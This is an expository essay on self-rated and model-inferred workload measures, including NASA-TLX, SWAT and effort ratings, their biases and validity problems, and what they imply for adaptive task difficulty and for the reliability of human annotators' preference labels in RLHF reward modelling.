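# Self-reported and model-inferred workload as signals for setting task difficulty: from trainees to the human raters of AI

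## Workload, difficulty and capacity, for trainees and for annotators

Adaptive difficulty means making a person's next task harder or easier according to a signal about that person. The signal can be the person's own report of how hard the last task was, or a model's estimate of it. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni, 2025) describes a virtual-reality attention game in which a player destroys blue and yellow cubes, each with the pointer of the matching colour. After sixty seconds the player picks one of three buttons: "Too Easy", "Just Right" or "Too Difficult". A model sorts the same minute into the same three classes, using eye movements, pupil size, pulse and skin conductance. The two can disagree. If the player presses "Too Difficult" and the model's output is "Too Easy", the cubes will come more slowly if the player's answer sets the next level, and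 faster if the model's output does.

Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They pay people, called annotators, to judge AI outputs, and software can decide which outputs each annotator sees. That software could ask annotators how heavy their workload is, or estimate it. Most of what psychologists know about errors in self-reported workload comes from students, test-takers and machine operators, so whether it applies to annotators needs checking. Doing so requires distinguishing between terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

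### Demand, workload, effort and capacity

Task demand is what a task requires, whoever does it. Remembering twenty words demands more than remembering five. Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that the task takes up, so the same list is a heavier workload for a child than for a memory champion. Mental effort is the capacity a person chooses to invest, which can be less than the task requires. Nobody can measure mental capacity directly, so in practice capacity means the hardest level at which a person can still perform to a stated standard, such as nine cubes out of ten. If the standard drops to seven out of ten, the same player's capacity goes up.

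People can put a lot of effort into an easy task and very little into a hard one. Someone filling in a visa application may check a date of birth five times, a trivial task, because a mistake would have serious consequences. *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens* (Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide, 2020) describes the opposite case, in which a student meets an unfamiliar kind of problem that is beyond them, says the class never learned how to do it, and gives up at once with almost no effort. An honest report of "very low effort" could come from this student or from one who found the problem easy. A system that took low effort as a sign of ease would give the student who gave up an even harder problem.

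Scores do not settle the matter either, because a person who works hard at a complex task may do about as well as on a simpler task that took less effort, as Scheiter and colleagues note. They also point out that cognitive load theory, the school of educational research that relies most on effort ratings, usually assumes students are motivated enough to invest all the effort they can. If that holds, effort tracks what the task requires, and a single rating can measure both. The assumption is fair for a keen student but much less safe for an annotator paid to get through a long queue of comparisons.

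The word "workload" has no agreed definition. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 68 definitions in *Human Mental Workload*. Several define it as the proportion of a person's total mental capacity in use at a given moment, which suits adaptive difficulty because it relates the task to the person. But this proportion can't distinguish a task that slightly exceeds a person's capacity from one that requires three times as much, because both use all of it. Longo and colleagues propose defining workload more broadly as the degree to which a task activates a finite pool of mental resources over time, given the surroundings and the person's characteristics. Surroundings matter because the same lesson demands more mental effort from students in a noisy classroom than in a quiet one.

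They also complain that many researchers write "mental workload" when they mean the difficulty setting that the experimenter chose in advance. The distinction matters because a model can learn to recognise the setting and still give its users little information about the person.

### Where a signal can come from

Longo and colleagues sort measures of workload into three families. The first is self-ratings, which people give on a single scale or on a questionnaire with several. Self-ratings are inexpensive to collect and work in almost any job. But people mostly give them after the task, from memory, and two people who give the same rating may not have experienced the same workload.

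Performance measures directly whether the work got done. It indicates little about how much effort the work took, and a score can fall for reasons unrelated to workload. Researchers sometimes add a secondary task, such as mental arithmetic, to find out how much spare capacity the main task leaves, but the secondary task can interfere with the main one.

The remaining family of measures is physiological and behavioural. Pupils widen and the heart speeds up as workload rises, and sensors can record both continuously without interrupting anyone. But pupils also respond to room lighting, and they stop responding to workload once a person is overloaded. Heart rate also rises with physical exertion. Longo and colleagues count response time as a measure of performance, while Scheiter and colleagues treat it as an objective sign of effort.

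Inferred workload is a model's estimate from any such record, or from the task alone. For example, a system could guess that comparing two long legal memos will be demanding before anyone has opened them. That guess is about task demand, and it becomes a guess about workload only when the system adds information about the reader.

The families of measures do not always agree. When self-rated workload and performance contradict each other, researchers call this a dissociation. For example, a player might hit a larger share of the cubes than before but report a heavier workload. Either signal could be misleading, or both could be accurate, with the hit rate measuring success and the rating measuring the effort it took.

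### The adaptive loop and two kinds of error

Every system of this kind takes a signal about the person, applies a rule, and sets the next task, which then produces a new signal. In the game that Szczepaniak and colleagues built, the difficulty setting is the time between cubes of the same colour, which starts at 2.6 seconds. "Too Easy" shortens the gap by 0.3 seconds, and "Too Difficult" lengthens it by the same amount. "Just Right" shortens it by 0.1 seconds to keep the difficulty from stagnating. After the disagreement described above, the second level has a gap of 2.9 seconds if the game uses the player's answer and 2.3 seconds if it uses the model's output.

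The rule for adjusting difficulty matters as much as the workload signal it uses. A player who answers "Just Right" every time, and so never asks for anything harder, still reaches the eighth and last level, with a gap of 1.9 seconds.

Errors in the signal can be noise, which averages out over repeated ratings, or bias, which shifts ratings in a consistent direction and remains after averaging. Suppose a task takes up 60 percent of a person's capacity, and the person rates it on five occasions at 52, 66, 58, 63 and 61 percent. Each rating is wrong, but the average is 60. If the person also added ten points every time, perhaps from dislike of the task, the average would be 70, and collecting more ratings would not correct it.

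A loop handles the two very differently. If a player presses "Too Difficult" once by accident, meaning "Just Right", the gap becomes 0.4 seconds longer than it should be, and four rounds of "Just Right" bring it back to where it was heading. Four rounds is half of an eight-level session, so noise can disrupt much of a short session. Another player might be able to keep hitting nine cubes in ten down to a gap of 1.7 seconds, but press "Too Difficult" whenever the gap is under 2.2 seconds and "Just Right" otherwise. Under the same rule, the gap falls to 2.1, jumps back to 2.4, and cycles between those values for as long as the game lasts. The loop is working as designed, but the gap never reaches 1.7 seconds, so the game can't measure what the player can do.

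A designer might want a model in the loop because of that second player. But a model can also be biased. The one in the game agreed with players' ratings only 36.7 percent of the time when it ran live, and it leaned towards "Too Easy". Players' ratings are an imperfect measure of workload, so the figure does not show whether the model or the players were wrong.

### The trainee and the annotator

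Trainees get harder work so that they learn. Mistakes are an expected part of training, and tasks slightly beyond a trainee's current ability may be the most useful. Once someone has scored the trainee's answers, they have no further use, because the purpose of the work is to improve the trainee.

An annotator's job is to judge AI outputs correctly, for example by choosing the better of two answers. These judgements, called labels, are used to train an AI system, and anything the annotator learns is a by-product. A level of difficulty that helps a trainee learn could make an annotator's labels worse.

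Performance is also harder to observe for annotators than for trainees. The game counts cubes, but many labels have no answer key because the preferred answer is often only the better of those shown and may itself be wrong, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Companies can include gold items, which are tasks whose correct label they already know, but these cover only cases that somebody has settled in advance.

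Annotators produce both labels, such as "Answer A is better", and self-ratings, such as "I am tired", "that was hard" or "I am not sure", and the two are easy to confuse. An error in a self-rating need not enter the training data, but if software uses self-ratings to assign items, the error changes who labels which items, and so affects the labels.

### How labels train a reward model

Lambert describes three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made labels so important to AI companies. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Annotators may record their preferences on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly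 reduce each rating to which answer was preferred before training.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has an underlying strength, and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

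P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent and a lead of two gives 88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score does not change it.

In training, developers know which answer the annotator chose from each pair, and they adjust the reward model so that the formula makes that choice more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and about 1.31 when it trails by one. The standard penalty includes nothing about the annotator, so labels from fresh and exhausted annotators get the same weight. Developers could seldom correct for this afterwards. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva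 and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets open to analysis usually include the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a time stamp, but mostly lack workload, breaks and time on task.

They use the formula to show why the distinction between bias and noise matters. Suppose rested annotators would choose two answers equally often, but a fifth of the labels come from people working under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points likelier to pick the first answer. That answer's overall share becomes 53 percent. With a hundred independent labels, chance moves the share by about five points, which hides the three-point shift. With ten thousand, chance moves it by half a point, so the reward model can learn the 53 percent quite precisely. The extra labels make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Fitting 53 percent instead of 50 gives the favoured answer a lead of about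 0.12 points in the reward model's score.

That is tiny for one pair, but if it recurs across a whole class of prompts, the final training step can enlarge it. Developers normally penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the favoured answer grow by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

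Shared working conditions make the problem harder to measure. If a thousand annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their judgements provide about as much information as those of 48 independent annotators. The size of the bias stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that all these figures are illustrative. They propose a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, but nobody has yet measured the correlation or shown that strain shifts preference labels in this way.

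Buying more labels may not make up for the errors annotators make under heavy workload. It would help if those errors were mostly noise, and Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while labels from AI models are the reverse. But that rule compares people with AI models, and Lambert also describes biases that get into preference data, such as a taste for longer answers. He lists the effect of repetitive labelling on annotators' preferences as an open question. Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts one at a dollar or more in 2026, against less than a cent for one from an AI model. On some broad tests, the best results have come from sending the difficult items to people and leaving most of the rest to AI. Annotators in such an arrangement would see a harder mix of work than before, which gives developers more reason to want a reliable signal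 of workload.

### Whether to override the annotator

If trainees' self-ratings err in a known direction, annotators' may err the same way, but that would not settle whether an AI system that assigns annotators' work should override their ratings. When a mistaken model pushes a trainee past "Too Difficult", the trainee loses a frustrating minute, and the next signal can correct the level. An annotator pushed too far may submit a batch of poor labels that nobody recognises as poor. An annotator who calls an item too hard may be underrating their own ability, like the player who never gets below a gap of 2.1 seconds, or may be the first person to notice that the item has no reliable answer.

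## What a self-rating of workload measures

Pressing one of three buttons is about the simplest form of self-rating. Researchers who study workload usually want more detail, and they most often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that came out of NASA's research on pilots in the 1980s. NASA now calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload. Some critics doubt that it measures workload at all, and their reasons affect how a system can safely use the scores.

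### Three instruments and how to score them

Hart and Staveland's 1988 *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes six scales on which a person rates a task just after finishing it. Mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort and frustration run from low to high. Performance runs from good to poor, because poor performance usually goes with heavier workload. For each scale, the person marks a point on a line, and the researcher converts the mark to a number out of 100.

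The person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times they pick a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight. Suppose an annotator has just compared two long answers under a deadline:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
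| Temporal demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 960 |

The weighted score is 960 divided by 15, or 64. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 310 divided by 6, or about 52. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which has a weight of one sixth in the plain average and zero in the weighted score. A system that gave easier items to anyone who scored above 60 would give them to this annotator if it used the weighted score, but not if it used the plain average.

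Hart and Staveland added the weights because people mean different things by "workload". In their early data, weighted scores varied between people by about 20 percent less, on average, than single ratings of overall workload. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) report that later analysis attributed this improvement to averaging several ratings, and they recommend the unweighted form. Their paper, *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, critiques how researchers in human-computer interaction use the questionnaire. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) makes a partial case for the weights. The paired comparisons used to set them take time and frustrate participants, but the answers add personal detail about where the workload came from.

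The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, or SWAT, requires more work before the task and less after it. The person first sorts 27 cards, one for every combination of low, medium and high time load, mental effort and psychological stress, from the lightest workload to the heaviest. The researcher then uses a statistical method called conjoint analysis to find values for the levels that reproduce the person's order, which gives each card a score on a 100-point scale. After a task, the person rates each of the three factors as low, medium or high, and the researcher looks up the matching card's score.

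Hart and Staveland, who were proposing a rival method, thought three levels were too coarse. They also objected that conjoint analysis requires independent factors, but ratings of time pressure, effort and stress rose together in their data. This second objection is weaker than it seems, because the method requires each factor to contribute separately to the person's ordering, which is possible even if stress and time pressure usually occur together.

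Educational researchers mostly use a single item that Paas introduced in 1992. Scheiter and colleagues describe it as a nine-point rating of invested mental effort, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The item covers only the effort a person chose to invest, while NASA-TLX combines what the task required, what the person put in and how well it went.

### How NASA-TLX came to have six scales

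The NASA researchers first asked people in many occupations which of 19 factors were equivalent to workload. More than 60 percent of respondents accepted at least 14 of them, so the everyday idea of workload was broad. The researchers then tested ten scales in a series of studies. Hart and Staveland analysed 16 of these studies, covering 247 people and 3,461 sets of ratings on tasks from mental arithmetic to simulated flight.

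Hart and Staveland chose scales for NASA-TLX that responded to changes in the task, tracked people's ratings of overall workload and added information the other scales lacked. They wanted no more than six, so that operators could answer on the job. They admit that merging mental and physical effort into one scale was arbitrary. They dropped fatigue because it seemed to be separate from workload, but most of the experiments had varied the order of conditions so that fatigue would cancel out. NASA-TLX therefore has no scale for an annotator to report being tired after six hours of comparisons.

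To validate NASA-TLX, its developers gave 13 tasks to six men. Together, the six ratings accounted for 78 to 90 percent of the variation in overall workload ratings, depending on the type of task. This close fit shows that the six scales capture what people mean by workload, but it shows little about whether those ratings are accurate, because both sets are self-ratings by the same people. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives NASA-TLX 38 percent on a checklist that grades how researchers developed a questionnaire.

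The scores were fairly repeatable. In a separate study, people rated two difficulty levels of three tasks, then rated them again four weeks later, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83. Ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than ratings on paper, although the pattern across tasks was nearly identical, so a cut-off based on paper ratings would be wrong for ratings on a computer.

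### Reliability, sensitivity and validity

A self-rating of workload is reliable if a person gives about the same rating to the same task on another day, or if answers to several questions about the same thing rise and fall together. It is sensitive if it changes when task demand changes. It is valid if it reflects workload and not something else.

A rating can be reliable and sensitive without being valid. If someone rates every task by how long it took, the ratings will be reliable, because the same task takes about as long next month, and sensitive, because harder tasks tend to take longer. But they measure duration, so a system that relied on them would misjudge tasks that are short and intense, or long and dull. Bias can also make ratings look more reliable. If some people add ten points to every rating, on every scale and every occasion, these stable differences between people raise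 the usual reliability statistics.

In an experiment by Babaei and colleagues, reliability and sensitivity did not go together. The 98 participants typed with a single key, pressing it when a moving highlight reached the right group of letters. The highlight moved once a second for one group of participants and twice a second for the other. The faster group needed about twice as many highlight steps per character.

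Unweighted NASA-TLX did well on reliability. Answers to the six scales were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, the standard statistic for this, was 0.74, and 0.7 is the usual threshold). Average scores were also stable across two rounds of typing, at 49.9 and 50.6, although people had just done an easy memory task before one round and a hard one before the other. This stability does not show that the questionnaire can detect differences in workload, because scores would be just as stable if everyone got 50 each time. The scores also did not reflect the difference in typing speed. The faster group averaged 48 and the slower group 52, a gap small enough to be chance.

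This is weaker evidence against NASA-TLX than it first appears. Each person typed at only one speed and so had nothing to compare it with, whereas an adaptive system changes the difficulty for the same person from one task to the next. The two versions may also have been too similar in difficulty. Babaei and colleagues doubt this, but twice as many steps at twice the speed take about the same time. By the experiment's formula, the averages work out at roughly 2.1 words a minute in the slow version and 2.0 in the fast one.

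### Measures that do not agree

Validity is harder to check because, as Hart and Staveland acknowledge, there is no objective standard to compare a rating with. Researchers therefore test whether different measures agree. If self-ratings, pulse and brain activity all measure workload, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others.

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested whether different measures of workload reflect a single underlying quantity. They had 150 people monitor a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, watching for threats, for changes in the scene, or for both at once. They recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity, eye movements and self-ratings. The individual measures were reliable, and several responded to the differences between scenarios, but the researchers found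 no general workload factor that would explain why the measures rise and fall together. Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014), in *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, had reported much the same, finding several factors that were each confined to one bodily system.

Two measures can both respond to demand and still be unrelated across people. Suppose that over three levels of rising difficulty, Ana rates her workload 20, 30 and 40 while her pulse goes from 80 to 85 to 90. Ben's ratings are 60, 70 and 80, and his pulse is 60, 65 and 70. The two measures are perfectly correlated within each person, but Ben has the higher ratings and the lower pulse. Differences between people in how they use a scale, or how fast their hearts beat, can outweigh the effect of the task.

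Self-ratings are also only loosely related to performance. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) collected ten correlations between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, from samples of 101 to 342 people. Only four showed the expected pattern, in which people who reported heavier workload did worse. The strongest was −0.35, which means workload scores accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in performance. The questionnaire's performance scale was clearly related to performance in seven of the ten cases, which suggests that people often knew they had done badly even though their overall workload score was a poor guide to it.

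Poor measurement explains some of the disagreement between workload measures. Matthews and colleagues (2019) accept that better methods would bring the measures closer together, but doubt that the measures would ever become interchangeable. People construct their awareness of workload from many cues, and it need not follow brain activity closely.

They also note that agreement may be better when researchers compare the same person at different times, as in Ana's case and Ben's. This matters for adaptive difficulty, which depends much more on whether a person's workload has gone up than on whether it is higher than somebody else's. Researchers who record pulse routinely subtract a resting value, but they rarely do the equivalent for self-ratings. They probably should, because in two samples that Babaei and colleagues cite, people who had nothing to do but wait still averaged 12 and 15 on NASA-TLX.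 However, subtracting one rating from another assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced.

### Whether the ratings can be added up

Averages of workload ratings can mislead if the ratings are ordinal, meaning that a person's 80 indicates only "more than 60". Places in a race are ordinal because they show the order of finish but not the size of the gaps. Averages make sense on an interval scale such as Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30.

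Suppose, for simplicity, that a person rates two tasks on only two scales, mental demand and frustration. Task X gets 60 and 40, an average of 50. Task Y gets 80 and 10, an average of 45, so X appears to impose the heavier workload. If the answers are only ordinal, any renumbering that keeps them in order is as good as the original. We could therefore replace every 80 with 100 and leave the other numbers alone. Task Y would then average 55 and rank above X, although the person's answers have not changed. Measurement theorists call a conclusion "meaningless" when it depends in this way on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

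Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) use "meaningless" in this sense in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. They found that researchers can usually treat each of the six scales as interval when analysing a population, but only as ordinal for an individual. They concluded that neither the weighted nor the unweighted combined score is meaningful, and recommend analysing the six scales separately. Hart and Staveland had noticed part of the problem, writing that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data". Babaei and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale represent unequal steps in workload.

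The combined score seems to work for comparing tasks. In Hart and Staveland's early data, weighted averages ranked experimental conditions almost exactly as people's direct ratings of overall workload did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But that figure comes from group averages, and an adaptive system has to act on one person's answers.

For such a system, the safest rule uses only the direction of change. If someone rates this task as more demanding than the last, the system can make the next one easier by a small fixed step, much as the game with the cubes does. A rule that cuts difficulty twice as much for a score of 80 as for a score of 65, because 80 is twice as far above a target of 50, assumes that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in workload, which may not be true.

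Keeping the scales separate also preserves information that is lost in the total. One annotator gives up on an item and rates it 90 for mental demand, 0 for physical demand, 20 for time pressure, 90 for performance (where higher is worse), 10 for effort and 60 for frustration. Another works hard and does well, with ratings of 60, 0, 50, 30, 80 and 50 in the same order. Both have an unweighted score of 45, but the annotator who gave up probably needs a different item, while the other may not.

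### A popular score without an agreed theory

Babaei and colleagues reviewed 270 papers that measured workload, published from 2011 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. All but two used NASA-TLX. In a random sample of 75, researchers used 22 terms for what NASA-TLX measured, including "task difficulty", "cognitive load" and "effort". Fourteen papers described changes to the scales, such as using seven points or ten. In *Tipping the Scales*, a University of Virginia thesis, Taylor adds that the questionnaire has no standard scale design and that researchers round the answers inconsistently.

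Researchers disagree about what workload is. Hart and Staveland define it as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance, whereas many later researchers define it as the share of a person's capacity in use. Unlike a share, which cannot exceed 100 percent, a cost has no obvious upper limit. A rating near the top of the scale could therefore mean that the task was very unpleasant or that the person had no capacity left, and a system that sets difficulty would ideally treat these cases differently. When developers train models on these ratings to infer workload, the models' estimates are ambiguous in the same way.

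Matthews and colleagues offer two replies in the 2019 paper. One, which they call operational, is to treat the score as a practical predictor without asking what it represents. "Workload" then means whatever the questionnaire and its scoring procedure produce, and the score is useful if it predicts something that matters, such as errors. Weak agreement with pulse or brain activity is not a problem on this view, and may even help, since measures that disagree can each add information to a prediction.

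A designer could set difficulty from self-ratings, but only after showing that the ratings predict the right outcome for that task. A correlation found in flight simulators, or with a differently worded form, would not be enough. In the typing experiment, NASA-TLX scores had a correlation of −0.23 with typing speed, which explains about 5 percent of the variation. The designer also needs measured outcomes to compare with the ratings, and in annotation these may exist only for gold items.

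Using workload ratings to set difficulty can also obscure whether they predict performance. If every high rating brings an easier task, good performance will start to follow high ratings, and anyone who checks the data later may conclude that the ratings were useless. To find out whether high ratings still predict poor performance, the designer would have to leave difficulty unchanged after a random sample of them.

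The other reply is that the score reflects something real about how people perceive themselves. Matthews and colleagues suggest that people who rate their workload are judging how well they are coping, given their goals and what they consider a reasonable amount of work. In three studies that they cite, people with higher NASA-TLX scores felt more threatened by the task and less in control of it, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 in size. They also tended to see the task as more of a challenge. In two of the three studies, workload scores were unrelated to performance.

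That pattern fits the proposal but does not prove it, because all these measures are self-reports, and people who tend to choose high numbers will do so on every questionnaire. Matthews and colleagues mention this risk and present the idea as a research programme, not a finished theory.

If they are right, a high rating is good evidence that a person feels overstretched but weak evidence that the person has reached capacity. The player who pressed "Too Difficult" while still able to hit nine cubes in ten may have been accurately reporting feeling overstretched.

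A feeling of overload still deserves a response, because people act on it. Hart and Staveland point out that operators who consider their workload excessive may behave as if they were overloaded even when the task demands little. They may drop tasks, respond quickly or lower their standards. An annotator in that state might start skimming the answers. An easier item might prevent this, but so might a break or more control over the pace, and we can't tell from the overall score which would work.

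## In which direction self-ratings are wrong

A researcher needs something to compare a rating with before calling it too high. This is simple for self-rated performance. If a student is on average 80 percent sure of each answer and gets 65 percent of them right, the student has overrated their performance by 15 percentage points. Workload and effort ratings are harder to check because, as Scheiter and colleagues point out, effort ratings and objective measures of effort share no unit. No pupil width corresponds to a 7 on a nine-point scale. Researchers can still show that something shifts people's ratings without changing the work, or that ratings and performance diverge. Most of what they know about errors in workload ratings comes from such evidence.

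When an adaptive loop sets task difficulty from self-ratings, people who overstate their workload or underrate their performance get tasks that are too easy. People who make the opposite errors get tasks that are too hard.

### Doing two easy things at once

In *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, Yeh and Wickens (1984) tried to predict when workload ratings and performance would diverge. They assumed that people have several pools of mental resources, such as one for spatial and one for verbal material. Two tasks that draw on the same pool interfere with each other much more than two that draw on different pools, and this affects performance. But people can report only what passes through working memory, the small amount of information they have in mind at any moment. Yeh and Wickens therefore expected ratings to reflect a person's total effort but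 miss much of the interference.

In three small experiments, people tracked a moving cursor with a joystick, searched their memory for items they had just learned, or did both at once. In the third experiment, ordinary tracking produced an average error of 0.153 and a workload rating of 1.00. When the experimenters split the display so that people had to watch two cursors, the error rose to 0.229 and the rating to 1.63. When they added an easy memory task instead, the error rose only to 0.171, but the rating rose to 1.65. People rated the two changes as about equally demanding, although the split display increased tracking error about four times as much. Combining the tasks also slowed memory responses slightly, from 0.48 to 0.54 seconds.

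Across the experiments, Yeh and Wickens made ten comparisons between an easy pair of tasks and a single hard one. Each time, the pair felt harder than people's performance on it suggested. The clarity of this result depended partly on which of three methods they used to put ratings and performance on a common scale.

Ratings erred the other way, understating the added difficulty, when two tasks competed for the same resource. Tracking is spatial, so a spatial memory task should disrupt it more than a verbal one. The spatial task added 0.038 to the tracking error, about twice the 0.018 that the verbal task added, but it raised rated workload by only about a third more (0.89 against 0.65). This evidence is less consistent, because the difference was no longer significant when the experimenters repeated the comparison with the split display.

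Extra effort also pushed ratings up. In one version of the tracking task, an unpleasant tone sounded when the cursor strayed outside a permitted zone, which gave people a reason to try harder. They reported a heavier workload than their tracking accuracy would ordinarily have predicted. Among people who reported a heavier workload when the zone was narrowed, some tracked more accurately and others tracked worse.

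One of the theory's predictions failed. Yeh and Wickens expected ratings to respond more to the demands of perceiving and thinking than to those of carrying out a response, but only one comparison showed this and the others showed the opposite. The theory got this new prediction wrong even though it was partly based on earlier data from the same kinds of task, which is a reason not to apply it mechanically to new kinds of work.

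These ratings may still be accurate measures of workload. Doing two easy tasks at once may take up more of a person's capacity than doing one hard task, in which case the rating is wrong only as a prediction of performance. Ratings can also be more informative than performance. *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* found that workload ratings distinguished easy from hard sessions more clearly than performance did, as we would expect if people work harder to keep their scores up.

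Ratings probably lose this advantage near the top of the scale. Yeh and Wickens cite an earlier experiment in which ratings changed less than performance did once people had a lot to remember. Ratings would then understate the difference between slight and severe overload, when that difference matters most for setting task difficulty.

### What people go by when they rate effort

Scheiter and colleagues suggest that people cannot reliably sense how much effort they have invested, so they infer it from cues such as how smoothly the task went, much as they infer whether they have learned something. The inference is biased unless the cue varies with effort.

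Feedback is a cue of the second kind. In three experiments that Scheiter and colleagues review, students solved problems, received fake feedback and then rated their effort. Students told they had done badly reported more effort than those told they had done well, and those who got no feedback fell in between. The feedback came after the work, so it could not have changed how much effort the students had made. An annotation platform that told raters they had failed a gold item just before asking about effort would probably get inflated ratings.

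Time is a better cue, but people rely on it heavily. Psychologists tested this online with 746 people in three experiments. One used riddles with a tempting wrong answer, such as one asking for the length of a row of 25 soldiers standing three metres apart (72 metres, not 75). The others used geometric puzzles and rotated figures. After each item, each group answered one of four questions: how much effort they had invested, how much effort the problem required, how difficult it was, or how confident they were in their answer.

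Ratings of effort and difficulty followed response time more closely than confidence did. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than either effort rating, and difficulty ratings did about as well as confidence. For the riddles, invested effort had no reliable link with accuracy. A system for predicting whether someone is likely to be wrong should therefore prioritize ratings of difficulty or confidence over ratings of effort.

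It is reasonable to judge effort by time, since long tasks usually take more effort. But the resulting ratings are misleading when a system treats effort as a sign of failure. Someone who slowly works out the correct answer, 72 metres, may report a lot of effort, while someone who quickly gives the wrong answer, 75, may report very little. The first rating overstates the person's trouble with the item, and the second understates it.

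People make a similar inference about their own learning and tend to take effort as a bad sign. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of −0.35 between mental effort and people's judgements of how well they had learned. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, a later meta-analysis, also included test results. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived effort went with a drop of 0.19 standard deviations in judged learning. Judged learning had a path coefficient of 0.29 to actual outcomes, and multiplying the two gives an indirect link of only about −0.05 between effort and outcomes. Learners give effort too much weight, and so tend to underrate what they learn from demanding work. Scheiter and colleagues describe a case in which this affects choices. Students found mixed practice more effortful than practising one type of problem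 at a time, judged it less effective and chose it less often, although it generally works better.

People can also base difficulty ratings on trivial cues. In *Subjective experience of difficulty depends on multiple cues*, people more often called a trial easy if they had responded quickly, if nothing on the screen suggested a competing response, or if the right response was the same as on the previous trial. Training changed how much weight they gave to speed or to competing responses. This could help improve ratings, but it also means that groups with different training may use the scale differently.

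### What came before

A workload scale has no fixed unit, so people have to decide what counts as high, probably by comparison with tasks they have already seen. An annotator who has only compared short replies might rate a pair of two-page answers at 90. After a week of comparing legal memos, the same annotator might rate that pair at 50. If ratings depend on the range of tasks in this way, adding harder tasks will lower the ratings of all the others.

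Yeh and Wickens found indirect support for the idea that people rate by comparison. They collected ratings after each trial and again at the end of each session, when people could look back over all the tasks. Ratings given after each trial correlated between sessions at 0.67 to 0.70, and those given at the end at 0.83. People were more consistent when they could compare all the tasks at once, which an annotator working through a queue cannot do.

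Experiments disagree on whether the difficulty of one task changes how people rate the workload of the next. Fischer (1995), in *The Effect of Previous Levels of Workload in a Simulated Flight Task*, discusses work by Hancock and colleagues in which people rated a task as heavier after an easier one and lighter after a harder one. Several flight simulator studies found no such effect. Fischer had 12 people fly three sessions of three trials to test whether task length, task difficulty or experimental design could explain these failures, and did not find the effect either. Voorheis, Moroney and colleagues (2005), in *In Search of Workload Context Effects Using a Compensatory Tracking Task*, replaced the flight simulation with a tracking task, again with 12 people, and also found no effect. Samples this small could easily miss a modest effect. The difference in difficulty between tasks may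 also have to be large before it changes people's ratings.

In *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking*, people did several simulated-flight tasks at low difficulty, then high, then the same low difficulty again, for four minutes each. Average NASA-TLX scores were 56.9, 76.5 and 51.6. People rated the second easy block about five points lower than the first, a change in the same direction as Hancock and colleagues found. But they had practiced for eight minutes by then, and practice can make a task less demanding. The sleep experiment in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* has the same problem, because people often gave lower workload ratings the second time they did equally difficult tasks. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of contrast with the hard block, an experimenter would need another group who did the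 easy task throughout.

Earlier load can also change what a rating predicts. In another experiment, 75 students played a peacekeeping game that paused every two minutes to let them rate their workload from 1 to 5. Students with higher average ratings did worse in every mission, with correlations from −0.43 to −0.56, stronger than in the NASA-TLX results Matthews and colleagues collected. The link between high ratings and poor performance was strongest some time after a surge in demand. People can absorb a surge for a while by working harder, so a high rating is a stronger warning of poor performance several minutes after a surge begins than at its start, when it may only mean that they are coping.

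Self-ratings can also change when a system asks for them less often. Scheiter and colleagues describe experiments in which students rated each task in a series and then rated the series as a whole. The overall rating was higher than the average of the separate ones, apparently because the hardest tasks stood out in memory, but lower than the rating of the most complex task. Another experiment found higher ratings after individual trials than after the whole task, so the direction of the difference may depend on how the question is asked.

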